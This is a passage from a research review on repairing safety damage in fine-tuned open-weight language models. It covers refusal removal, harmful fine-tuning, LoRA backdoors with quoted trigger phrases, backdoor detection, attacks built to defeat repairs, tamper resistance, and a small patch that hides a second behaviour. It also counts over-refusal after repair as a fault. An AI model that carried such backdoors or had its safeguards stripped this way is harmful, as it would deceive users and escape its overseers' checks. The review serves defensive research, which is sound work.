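The projection repaired damage inside the subspace, repaired some of it when the donor lay partly inside, and did nothing useful when the donor lay outside. The donor outside the subspace stayed dangerous under adaptive attack, at 60 per cent after projection compared with 62 per cent before.

The same loss of refusal can come from different weight changes, which is a problem for the idea of a single safety subspace. Ma and colleagues measured six public models whose makers had tried to remove refusal from Qwen. Five were clearly unsafe, with attack success between 42 and 68 per cent, but their overlaps ranged from 0.001 to 0.99. Fine-tunes on maths, code, medicine, finance and law also had overlaps of about 0.001. Screening donors by overlap would therefore accept the worst of the retrained models along with the harmless ones.

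Ma and colleagues also compared their method with a version of SafeMERGE that deletes a matrix's whole update if enough of it lies inside the subspace. Unlike the original, this version doesn't blend in a safe model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method. It deleted 57 of 339 updates and brought attack success on plain requests to 16.5 per cent, about the same as projection. Those 57 were probably everything the donor had changed. Abliteration usually targets the token embeddings and the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, which comes to 57 matrices in Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model.

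These experiments show that deleting the wrong directions doesn't help with damage outside the subspace. They leave open whether a repair has to act on the right directions, because SubSafe-Merge can only remove parts of a donor. RESTA and TRACE instead add new weights that push the model towards refusal, and Ma and colleagues didn't try either on the donors that projection had missed.

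## What can be done when nobody knows where the change was made?

Someone who downloads a merged or fine-tuned model may not know how its makers trained it, let alone which weights carry a problem. If they also have the original model, they can compare the two sets of weights or build a patch. Without it, they can still search for bad behaviour using test prompts, retrain the whole model or correct it as it runs.

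### Comparing the model with its original

If the model learned nothing worth keeping from the fine-tune, the repairer can go back to the original model. Otherwise, they can subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. The difference, ΔW, contains every change but doesn't show which ones matter, and ranking the changes by size may point to the wrong weights.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B to recognise prompt injections, which are attempts to sneak instructions into a model's input. In the backdoored versions, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (a reference to an internet standards document) made the model label an attack as harmless. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the backdoor succeed 100 per cent of the time, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95 per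 cent.

Qwen's MLP blocks have three matrices. The "gate" and "up" matrices take their input from the residual stream, and the "down" matrix writes the result back. Updates to the gate matrices were 2.9 per cent larger in backdoored adapters than in clean ones, the biggest difference of any matrix type, compared with 1.9 per cent for the down matrices. Lelle then ran a backdoored adapter while copying in the outputs of one type of matrix from a clean adapter, four layers at a time. At best, this cut attack success from 73.3 per cent to 10.0 per cent with the gate outputs and to 3.3 per cent with the down outputs.

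Lelle concludes that the down matrices are the strongest cause. But their output includes the effects of the altered gate and up matrices, so copying it cancels the changes in all three. The test also used only one pair of adapters and 30 prompts. Neither the sizes nor the copying shows which weights a repairer should edit.

Methods for finding the layers that matter for safety also disagree. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, scaled the weights of one layer at a time up and down by a fraction α, either 0.1 or 0.2. They counted how often the model refused harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "kill time", and gave each layer the score

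(refusals when scaled up − refusals when scaled down) / α

using whichever α gave the higher score. For example, 30 refusals one way and 10 the other at α = 0.1 give a score of 200. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 scored +200 and its neighbour, layer 12, scored −185. The five layers with the largest scores in either direction included two of the top five from one earlier method and none of the top five from two others.

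This disagreement mattered little for the repair. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that was 10 per cent harmful, then trained a repair adapter on only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring layers. In Mistral-7B, harmful answers fell from 49.4 to 0.1 per cent with the chosen layers and to 0.2 per cent with the others. In Qwen2.5-7B, they fell from 3.2 to 0.2 per cent with the chosen layers and to 0.9 per cent with the others. A repair can therefore work without the layers that the diagnostic picked out, though this isn't a clean test of location, because the other layers presumably gave the adapter many more weights to train.

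### How much a repair relies on location

SafeTune is a software library that collects dozens of repair methods and tests them in the same way. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, who built it, order the methods that patch a finished model by how much of it they change:

- the whole model, as in task arithmetic
- a subspace of the weights
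- selected layers, as in SafeMERGE
- selected neurons
- a circuit, meaning a small set of connected components

A narrower edit depends more on correctly locating the parameters that affect safety. A patch to the whole model is certain to include those parameters, but it also changes weights that have nothing to do with the problem.

Before comparing repairs, Seth and colleagues measured how much ordinary fine-tuning reduces safety. They trained rank-16 adapters on harmless data for 16 combinations of model and subject, changing only attention matrices. The table shows the average refusal rate (%) over seven sets of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and the change afterwards in percentage points.

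| Model | Before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1 | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1 | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5 | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusal rates fell in 15 of the 16 cases, but the subject of the training data did not reliably predict the size of the drop. Training on code lowered the rate by 64.5 points in one model and 0.3 in another. The measured rate also depended on the test. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5 per cent of the requests in one set and 22.1 per cent in another. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since scoring for the second set counts only typical refusal phrases and would miss refusals worded differently.

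Seth and colleagues then compared three repairs, none of which requires knowing which weights the fine-tune damaged. Task arithmetic adds a safety vector, which they obtained by training a model with DPO on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. Constrained retraining discards the damaged model and repeats the fine-tune from the original, adjusting the gradients to protect safety. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the damaged model to make harmful answers less likely, much like DPO with only the rejected answers, and uses ordinary examples to preserve its other abilities. These are the average refusal rates:

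| Model and fine-tune | Original | Damaged | Task arithmetic | Constrained retraining | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.967 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 0.803 | 0.519 | 0.728 | 0.936 | 0.828 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 0.803 | 0.511 | 0.711 | 0.950 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 0.781 | 0.136 | 0.680 | 0.890 | 0.991 |

Task arithmetic takes seconds and was enough for the mild damage from maths training. The two slower methods did better when the damage was worse. However, constrained retraining started from the original model, so it never had to undo any damage. It also requires the fine-tuning data. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

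Nine of the 12 repaired models refused more than the original did. SafeTune can measure how often a model refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but the comparison doesn't include that figure. NPO's 0.991 could therefore reflect a very good repair or a model that now refuses too much.

### A clinical assistant and a loan adviser

Two case studies show what can go wrong with these methods. In the first, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and the model's refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent.

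Adding a safety vector at full strength reduced refusal to 13.5 per cent and accuracy on medical questions from 50.6 to 20.7 per cent. Guessing would give about 25 per cent on these four-option questions, so the patch had probably broken the model in general. At a fifth of the strength, the same method raised refusal to 72.0 per cent and left medical accuracy at 50.0 per cent. SafeMERGE, which changes only selected layers, also reached 72.0 per cent refusal, with slightly higher medical accuracy (53.1 per cent) and better results on a second set of harmful requests. Choosing the right strength therefore mattered far more here than restricting the edit to selected layers.

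The second case was an adviser fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. The model's refusal rate on general safety tests fell only slightly, from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. But it refused none of the prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, and 95.8 per cent of its answers to them used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision, up from 66.7 per cent before the fine-tune.

SafeTune's diagnosis pointed mainly to the later layers. Strong steering there severely damaged the model's usefulness. Gentler steering in early layers, on top of a weight patch, worked better:

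| Version | General refusal (%) | Fair-lending refusal (%) | Biased answers (%) | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5 | 8.3 | 66.7 | 0.341 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 0.524 |
| Patched | 93.5 | 4.2 | 91.7 | 0.616 |
| Patched and steered | 97.5 | 8.3 | 83.3 | 0.622 |

The two attempts at steering differed in strength as well as location, so they don't show that the best place to repair a model is away from the fault. Gentle steering in the late layers might have worked too. The gains on fair lending were also small. All the fair-lending and bias figures are multiples of 1/24, which suggests a test of only 24 prompts. If so, steering added one refusal and removed two biased answers, and the repaired model was still more biased than the original.

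### One patch for a family of models

The Safety Direction Adapter is a patch for public fine-tunes whose history the repairer doesn't know. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, build it once from an aligned original and add it to any fine-tune of that model. In each layer they compute a refusal direction v of length one from the original's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, as LoRA-Patch does. Each matrix W that writes to the residual stream then gets the update

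ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

The patch has rank one because its every output is a multiple of v. Suppose v is (1, 0) and the original matrix turns some input into (5, 3). With λ = 0.2, the patch adds (1, 0) for that input, however fine-tuning changed the matrix. If the fine-tuned matrix gives (1, 3), the patched one gives (2, 3). The patch pushes the model towards refusal but restores neither the original output nor the original weights.

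Han and Takahashi tested the patch on fine-tunes of four models. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on resisting harmful requests, resisting requests for help with cyberattacks, answering harmless prompts, and general knowledge and reasoning. Each cell gives the original model's score, the average score of its fine-tunes, and their average score after patching.

| Family | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Harmless prompts | General ability |
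|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.8 / 50.9 / 59.3 | 61.0 / 56.1 / 59.1 | 27.4 / 30.0 / 27.9 | 16.9 / 7.3 / 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 / 64.7 / 68.2 | 62.3 / 60.1 / 69.0 | 46.4 / 26.3 / 24.4 | 31.2 / 22.0 / 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 / 66.0 / 67.2 | 74.9 / 66.6 / 70.5 | 35.1 / 31.3 / 26.9 | 36.5 / 23.1 / 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 / 52.7 / 58.3 | 66.5 / 66.6 / 69.6 | 44.6 / 41.1 / 33.5 | 51.4 / 43.0 / 40.5 |

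The patch improved both safety scores in every family and made the models less willing to answer harmless prompts. A fixed patch can be the wrong repair, as it was for the Qwen3-1.7B fine-tunes. On average they were already as safe as the original model, and their main fault was refusing too much, which the patch made slightly worse.

The patch also made some models worse, which the overall averages don't show. Three of the Llama-3.2-1B fine-tunes, Vikhr, CyberXP and code-instruct, lost between 1.1 and 2.0 points on the average of the four scores. Vikhr was already safer than the original model before the patch, so there was little safety to recover. Computing v with general instructions as the harmless prompts, instead of prompts from tests of over-refusal and general ability, turned Vikhr's loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5.

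RESTA, which adds a full safety vector, gave the Llama-3.2-1B fine-tunes the same average gain of 2.3 points. It improved safety less than the rank-one patch did, but made the models slightly more likely to answer harmless prompts.

It's hard to know in advance which models will benefit from the patch. Han and Takahashi measured how far each fine-tune had turned the model's refusal direction, but this didn't predict how well the patch worked. The safety scores are also uncertain, because the three language models used as judges all agreed on only 22.4 per cent of answers. Using only one judge could turn an average safety gain into a loss.

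### When only the altered weights remain

Without the original model, a repairer can't compute ΔW or run the two models side by side, which the repair that copied 17 attention heads requires. NeWTral needs the adapter as a separate file. Other methods are still available.

One option is to retrain the model without choosing a location. NPO, which works this way, needs only the damaged model, examples of harmful answers and examples of ordinary ones. But the repairer has to know what the harm looks like to write the harmful examples.

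Another option is to steer the damaged model with a refusal direction estimated from its own activations, but the fine-tune may have changed that direction. Han and Takahashi compared the refusal directions of the original Llama-3.2-1B and its fine-tunes and found cosine similarities from 0.18 to 1.00, so some fine-tunes had kept almost the same direction and others had nearly lost it.

A repairer can also train a safety adapter and switch it on only when a request looks harmful. Zhang and colleagues do this with their two-layer adapter. They compare the activation for a new prompt with stored activations for known harmful and harmless prompts, and switch the adapter on if

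average cosine with harmful prompts − average cosine with harmless prompts > 0

For example, if the cosines are 0.7 and 0.5, the difference is 0.2 and the adapter is on. When the adapter is off, the fine-tuned model answers unchanged, which protects its useful skills. In sorting news by topic, accuracy was 84.3 per cent with this switch and 72.7 per cent with the adapter always on. Zhang and colleagues used the original model to choose the two layers, but other layers worked nearly as well, so someone repairing a model without access to the original could probably choose them differently.

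The method depends on recognising harmful requests. It cut the rate of harmful answers to nearly zero on ordinary harmful requests, but only from 66.8 to 61.5 per cent when an attacker translated the requests into Zulu.

In their guide to these options, Seth and colleagues recommend constrained retraining for people who control the training, steering and filters for people who can't change the weights, and a quick patch for people with compatible reference models, followed by NPO if the patch fails. They derived the guide entirely from models they had damaged themselves, so it's an open question whether it works for a downloaded model with an unknown history.

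### Looking for a hidden trigger

These repairs mostly concern lost refusal, which shows up when someone makes a harmful request. A backdoor may not show up at all, so the repairer first has to discover that it exists.

Scanning an adapter's weights can detect backdoors very well when they resemble the ones used to train the detector. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. One statistic is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values, which is 0.8 if the values are 8, 1 and 1. They trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, and it then classified 100 new ones without error in each of three model families. But the new backdoors used the same two types of trigger as the training examples, and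 nobody had designed them to evade the scan.

Lelle found that measures of this kind of concentration did little better than guessing. Variation in the size of the update between modules did separate 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On the 7-billion-weight model, however, a backdoored adapter scored higher on that measure than a clean one only 65 per cent of the time (guessing would give 50). A repairer would therefore need known clean and backdoored adapters for the same base model to find out which measure to trust.

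Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a language model to look for backdoors in ΔW. The backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address. A script listed the tokens that the weight changes affected most, and the language model compared this list with a description of what the fine-tune was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description allowed the change of address, it flagged only 1 of the 47, so the description helped separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. It flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters.

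Behavioural probes don't require the original weights. Lelle added various phrases to the start of known attacks and measured how often each phrase made the model label the attacks harmless. The warning sign was a large gap between the most effective phrase's success rate and the average, such as 53 per cent against 9 per cent.

The gap measure caught all 30 backdoored adapters even without the exact trigger, as long as the list included references to other RFCs. The backdoor had generalised to those, but much less to references to other technical standards. With no RFCs on the list, the gap measure caught 25 of the 30, and the five it missed were weaker backdoors that didn't always work. The threshold Lelle set on the smaller Qwen model also worked on the 7-billion-weight one. But for another trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the gap measure failed completely when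 the list contained nothing similar.

### Behaviour that the tests don't provoke

If a fraction p of prompts provokes a bad answer, the chance that n randomly chosen prompts all get good answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, that is about 5 per cent. So 300 good answers in a row are fairly strong evidence that the model misbehaves on less than 1 per cent of prompts like those in the test. They are almost no evidence of how the model responds to a phrase that ordinary users never type but an attacker can use every time.

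A repairer can learn more from each prompt by looking at the probabilities of possible answers as well as the model's answer. Bulut ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary coding tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. Given this list, the language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters, even though the tester didn't know the trigger. Apparently the backdoor made the wrong address slightly more likely even on ordinary tasks. This method needs the original model for comparison, and it would miss a backdoor that leaves those probabilities unchanged.

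The loan adviser's bias became visible once someone wrote prompts about fair lending. If a backdoor has a secret trigger, the repairer may not know which prompts would expose it, and then can't tell whether a repair has affected it. Task arithmetic, NPO or steering could remove the backdoor, weaken it or leave it intact, and the refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests could be the same in all three cases.

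## Does a repair hold when someone can modify the weights again?

Even a repair that completely removes a problem may not last once other people have the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers decides which version its users get, but nobody has that control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A user can leave out a patch distributed as a separate file, return to an earlier version still online, or fine-tune the model again. They can do any of this without locating the repair, and the new training may change weights that the repairer never considered.

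People can undo a repair without meaning any harm. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench* and found that even harmless fine-tuning generally made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. The paper groups defences by whether they act before release, during later fine-tuning, or after it. The last two require control over the training or its result, which a company has if it fine-tunes models for its customers. A developer who publishes the weights has to build in the defence before release.

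### Finding the layer where refusal comes back

One idea is to find the layers that matter most for refusal and protect them. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, by Jungseob Lee and colleagues, tests this on six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They trained LoRA adapters on harmful requests with compliant answers. After 100 examples, refusal fell from above 90 per cent to at most 6 per cent in every model. To find out where refusal had been lost, they used a form of activation patching:

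1. Run the original and the damaged model side by side on the same text.
2. At one layer, replace the damaged model's activations with the original's, both for the prompt and for every new token of the answer.
3. Let the damaged model's remaining layers finish the computation, and see whether it refuses.
4. Repeat this at other layers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal came back abruptly between layers 12 and 15. The model refused in at most 5 per cent of cases when activations were copied at layer 12, and in 77 to 91 per cent when they were copied at layer 15. As a control, Lee and colleagues copied activations that the original model had computed for a harmless prompt. The model then refused in at most 10 per cent of cases, so inserting the original model's activations wasn't enough alone to make it refuse.

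The harmful training had also changed the layers above 15, but those layers still produced refusals when they received clean input, so the damage that mattered seemed to be in layer 15 and below.

The damaged models' activations also still differed between harmful and harmless prompts. A simple classifier that Lee and colleagues had trained on the original models' activations usually scored harmful prompts higher than harmless ones when applied to the damaged models. This is weaker evidence that safety survived the damage than it may seem, because activations from three models without safety training separated the prompts almost as well.

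### Freezing those layers

If the important damage is in the lower layers, freezing them during training should preserve refusal. Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to roughly the depth where refusal had come back and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. They counted explicit refusals and also used Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, to judge the same answers. The ranges below are percentages across three training runs.

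| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal before attack | Refusal after attack with freeze | Unsafe answers without freeze | Unsafe answers with freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 |
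| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 |

The freeze didn't preserve refusal in any of the models, but it made the answers less harmful, especially in OLMo-2-13B. Many of the safer answers repeated the request and then said it was illegal or unethical, which doesn't count as an explicit refusal but doesn't help the person asking either. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model had much less effect on harmfulness, so the choice of layers mattered somewhat.

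Lee and colleagues then repeated the patching on the models they had attacked with frozen layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they tried several boundaries:

| Frozen layers | Layer where refusal comes back |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0–5 | 15 |
| 0–11 | 15 or 18 |
| 0–17 | 27 or 28 |
| 0–23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or later |

Once the freeze covered the original location, the damage moved to much higher layers. In the first attack, the changes to the upper layers weren't enough on their own to stop refusal, but training only those layers produced changes that were large enough to do so. The total weight update shrank to as little as 55 per cent of its original size, while the average change to each still-trainable matrix grew by up to 57 per cent. In the other five models, refusal came back between two and nine layers above the frozen part.

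The first measurement was therefore correct about that fine-tune but didn't predict where the next one would cause damage. Hase and colleagues had similarly found that locating a fact in a model isn't enough to know where to edit it.

Protecting only a band of middle layers has the same weakness. In all six models, training only the bottom four layers reduced refusal to 32 per cent or less. An earlier defence, SPPFT, freezes a middle band that its developers identified separately for each model. On four of those models, refusal after a harmful fine-tune was at most 19 per cent, and freezing the chosen band worked no better than freezing an equally wide band elsewhere. SPPFT's developers had tested it on ordinary and backdoored data, so these results don't contradict theirs.

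The exceptions included OLMo-2-13B, which still refused 90 to 96 per cent of harmful requests after the attack when only its last layer was trainable. But freezing all the other layers presumably leaves little room for useful fine-tuning.

### Accidents are easier to prevent

Freezing the lower layers worked much better when there was less harmful data. With five harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B kept a refusal rate of 91 to 96 per cent, compared with at most 5 per cent without freezing. The protection still held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25.

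Lee and colleagues also trained the model on sets of 100 examples in which some were harmful and the rest were ordinary instructions, as might happen when a customer hasn't checked their data:

| Harmful share of the data (%) | Refusal without freeze (%) | Refusal with freeze (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10 | 74–92 |
| 15 | 0–2 | 8–14 |
| 35 | 0–2 | 0–4 |

The model learned the ordinary task nearly as well with the freeze as without it. This makes freezing useful to a company that fine-tunes models for customers and expects a few bad examples. It doesn't protect against a customer who chooses the share of harmful data. It also doesn't help once the weights are public, because anyone can then train any layer.

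### Removing the strongest directions of an update

Lee and colleagues also tested a repair applied after fine-tuning. They split each ΔW into rank-one pieces, as Abro and Tahir did, but deleted the two largest pieces instead of the small ones.

On four models, this repair restored refusal to between 76 and 100 per cent. Deleting two random directions never raised refusal above 26 per cent. However, random directions also carry much less of the update, so the comparison isn't a fair test of whether the largest ones are special. The repaired models refused fewer than 1 per cent of harmless prompts on average. By contrast, another repair in the same study, which steered Qwen2.5-14B along its original refusal direction, restored refusal to 98 per cent but also made the model refuse 66 per cent of harmless prompts.

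All these successes came from short fine-tunes that changed only attention matrices. On Llama-3.1-8B, the repair had restored 99 per cent of the original refusal rate. When the adapter covered the MLP matrices too, the figure fell to 74 per cent, and when training also lasted eight passes instead of three, it fell to 35 per cent. Neither change was an attempt to defeat the repair. The averages for the wider adapter show how the update changed as training went on:

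| Passes through the data | Size of the update | Share of squared size in the top two pieces (%) | Refusal after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 50.4 | 85 |
| 2 | 0.323 | 54.8 | 79 |
| 3 | 0.465 | 59.0 | 71 |
| 5 | 0.614 | 60.1 | 41 |
| 8 | 0.697 | 60.5 | 34 |

The repair removed a growing share of the update but worked less and less well. One likely reason is that the remainder of the update also grew. Based on these averages, its squared size was about nine times as large after eight passes as after one. The remainder may have been enough to suppress refusal without the top two pieces.

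An attacker who knew about the repair could defeat it entirely. Lee and colleagues designed one fine-tune to do this, and the model's refusal rate after the repair was zero.

To tell when the method had failed, Lee and colleagues built a detector from the singular values of 75 harmless fine-tunes and set it to raise few false alarms. It flagged only 3 of 14 failed repairs. All 3 came from the attack designed to defeat the repair, while 10 of the 11 it missed were ordinary harmful fine-tunes.

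### Does projection do more than shrink the update?

CSULoRA's tests did not establish whether choosing a safety subspace works better than shrinking the whole adapter. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches using a projection modelled on Safe LoRA. At its strictest setting, the projection reduced the update to 8 to 17 per cent of its original size. The control shrank each matrix's update by the same amount as the projection did, without changing its direction.

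| Harmful fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal after projection (%) | Refusal after equal shrinkage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, attention and MLP matrices | 88–96 | 48–78 |
| Ordinary, attention matrices only | 80–94 | 28–70 |
| First attack designed against top-two removal | 94–98 | 94–98 |
| Second attack designed against top-two removal | 92–94 | 92–94 |

For ordinary fine-tunes, the directions mattered, which gives some support to the idea behind Safe LoRA. However, these adapters contained only harmful training, so the test doesn't show how much of a useful skill would survive such a large reduction. For the two designed attacks, projection had no advantage over simple shrinkage. Shrinkage also worked well on the attack that had completely defeated top-two removal, so an attack built against one repair can be weak against another. Lee and colleagues didn't test attacks designed against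 the projection.

All of these experiments used at most 100 harmful examples from a single dataset. The projection, the detector and the full series of frozen boundaries were tested on only one model.

### Training a model to resist later fine-tuning

Since a publisher can't control what happens to a model after releasing its weights, many researchers have tried to make the weights hard to retrain. Hossain and colleagues tested these defences. For each combination of model and attack, they searched for the training settings that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

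All 21 models, including five with published defences, reached at least 0.74 under the worst attack. TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, had the best result, lowering the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. Some of that drop came from not following the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

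Hossain and colleagues also built defended models using seven methods, none of which withstood the full attacks. Some did better against a weaker attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. With a defence called Booster tuned for this weaker attack, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score afterwards was 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence. As with freezing, the protection was much better suited to accidents than to a determined attacker.

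Model immunization is a related approach, in which a developer simulates a harmful fine-tune and adjusts the weights until it works badly. Its weakness is that real attackers needn't train the way the simulation did. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four such methods, mainly on image models. They measured protection as

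100 × (U − U′)/U

where U is how well the original model learns the unwanted skill and U′ is how well the immunized model learns it. If those scores are 0.8 and 0.6, the protection is 25. A negative value means that immunization has made the skill easier to learn.

One method protected several artists' styles from imitation at once. Its average protection was 20.8 when the attacker trained as the developer had expected, but −5.3 after one simple change to the training settings. The other methods also lost much of their protection when the attacker's data or settings differed from those the developer had simulated. Anticipating a particular change didn't reliably help. When Li, Wang and colleagues included more varied examples in the immunization, another variation still weakened it.

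BECON, a newer method for language models, has more modest aims. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it, and that stronger resistance reduces general performance somewhat. Slowing an attacker can still be worthwhile if it makes the attack expensive enough, but the evidence for the delay depends on which attacks the researchers tried.

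### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal is especially hard to protect because a model that refuses to explain something usually retains the knowledge needed to do so, and training it on a few examples is enough to make it answer. Removing the knowledge should make an attack harder, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it. This is a reason to filter the data before training.

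*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported the best-known success. Removing text on hazardous biology from the pre-training data produced models that resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, with no loss of general ability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that leaving out viral proteins had a similarly selective effect, making protein models worse at those proteins but not at others.

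In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenged this result. Different sets of weights can compute the same outputs, as the example of reordered hidden units showed. Reordering doesn't affect how fast a model learns, but some other ways of rewriting the weights do. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of two Deep Ignorance models with 6.9 billion weights each, without changing their outputs, and then trained them on questions about hazardous biology. These are the average accuracies after 293 training steps:

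| Model | Questions used in training (%) | New questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

The results support the conclusion that part of the measured resistance came from the form of the weights and not from missing knowledge. This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering. On new questions, the faster filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, although with three runs each the gap may be due to chance. The main comparison also rewrote only the filtered model into a faster form. If rewriting can speed up the unfiltered model too, filtering may regain some of its advantage. The test of 293 steps is also short compared with 10,000.

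Rosati and colleagues also use a model with one weight to show that removing behaviour is different from removing information. The weight starts at 0, and a harmful example moves it halfway to either 1 or −1, so it becomes ±0.5. Each harmless example after that moves it halfway back to 0. After ten of them, the weight is about ±0.0005, and the harmful example has almost no effect on the output, but the sign still shows which harmful example the model was trained on. They also construct the opposite case, a model that contains no information about the harmful task but can learn it in a single step. So neither the behaviour nor the information in the weights determines how long relearning will take.

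### Suppressing knowledge during pre-training

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict chosen text worse. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the pre-training text. Once every 50 training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. In Ilharco and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent had destroyed GPT-2's ability to write, but the ordinary training steps in *DETER* kept general performance nearly unchanged.

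They measured resistance by how much medical text a model needed in fine-tuning before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The figures are in millions of tokens:

| Model size (weights) | Documents filtered | Medical words filtered | Documents filtered, then RMU | Documents filtered, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
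| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Retraining the largest model took about 20 times as much compute after suppression as after filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. RMU, applied after pre-training, added little resistance to retraining. Shilov and colleagues also found that the effects of intervening during training withstood relearning much longer than those of RMU.

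An attacker still needs very little training data, though. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01 per cent of the roughly 20 billion used to pre-train the largest model. The 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* aren't directly comparable, because that study used larger models and tested performance on hazardous biology. Suppression also made the largest model somewhat worse at biology questions than filtering alone did. In a longer attack, suppression's advantage over word filtering on medical questions eventually disappeared.

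Filtering and suppression have to happen before the model is finished, so they can't help someone who has downloaded a damaged model. It's also unclear how they would protect a general behaviour like refusal, which doesn't depend on a separate body of knowledge that a developer could leave out.

### Trusting someone else's patch

Most people who use open models don't do their own repairs, so they may have to rely on a patch from a stranger. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) shows why a patch isn't trustworthy just because it changes very few weights.

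The starting point was a real patch for Qwen3.5-0.8B, written by another language model. It changed 130,188 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total, and greatly improved the model's maths. Mendoza-Smith made a second version that changed only those weights but also added a harmless hidden behaviour, which made the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt.

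| Version | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Phrase with tag (%) | Phrase without tag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 7.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Original patch | 51.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch with hidden behaviour | 50.5 | 94.7 | 0 |

Someone who checked only which weights had changed and how much the maths had improved would have no reason to suspect the second patch. Its total change was about one and a half times as large as the original's, but a user with only one version can't make that comparison.

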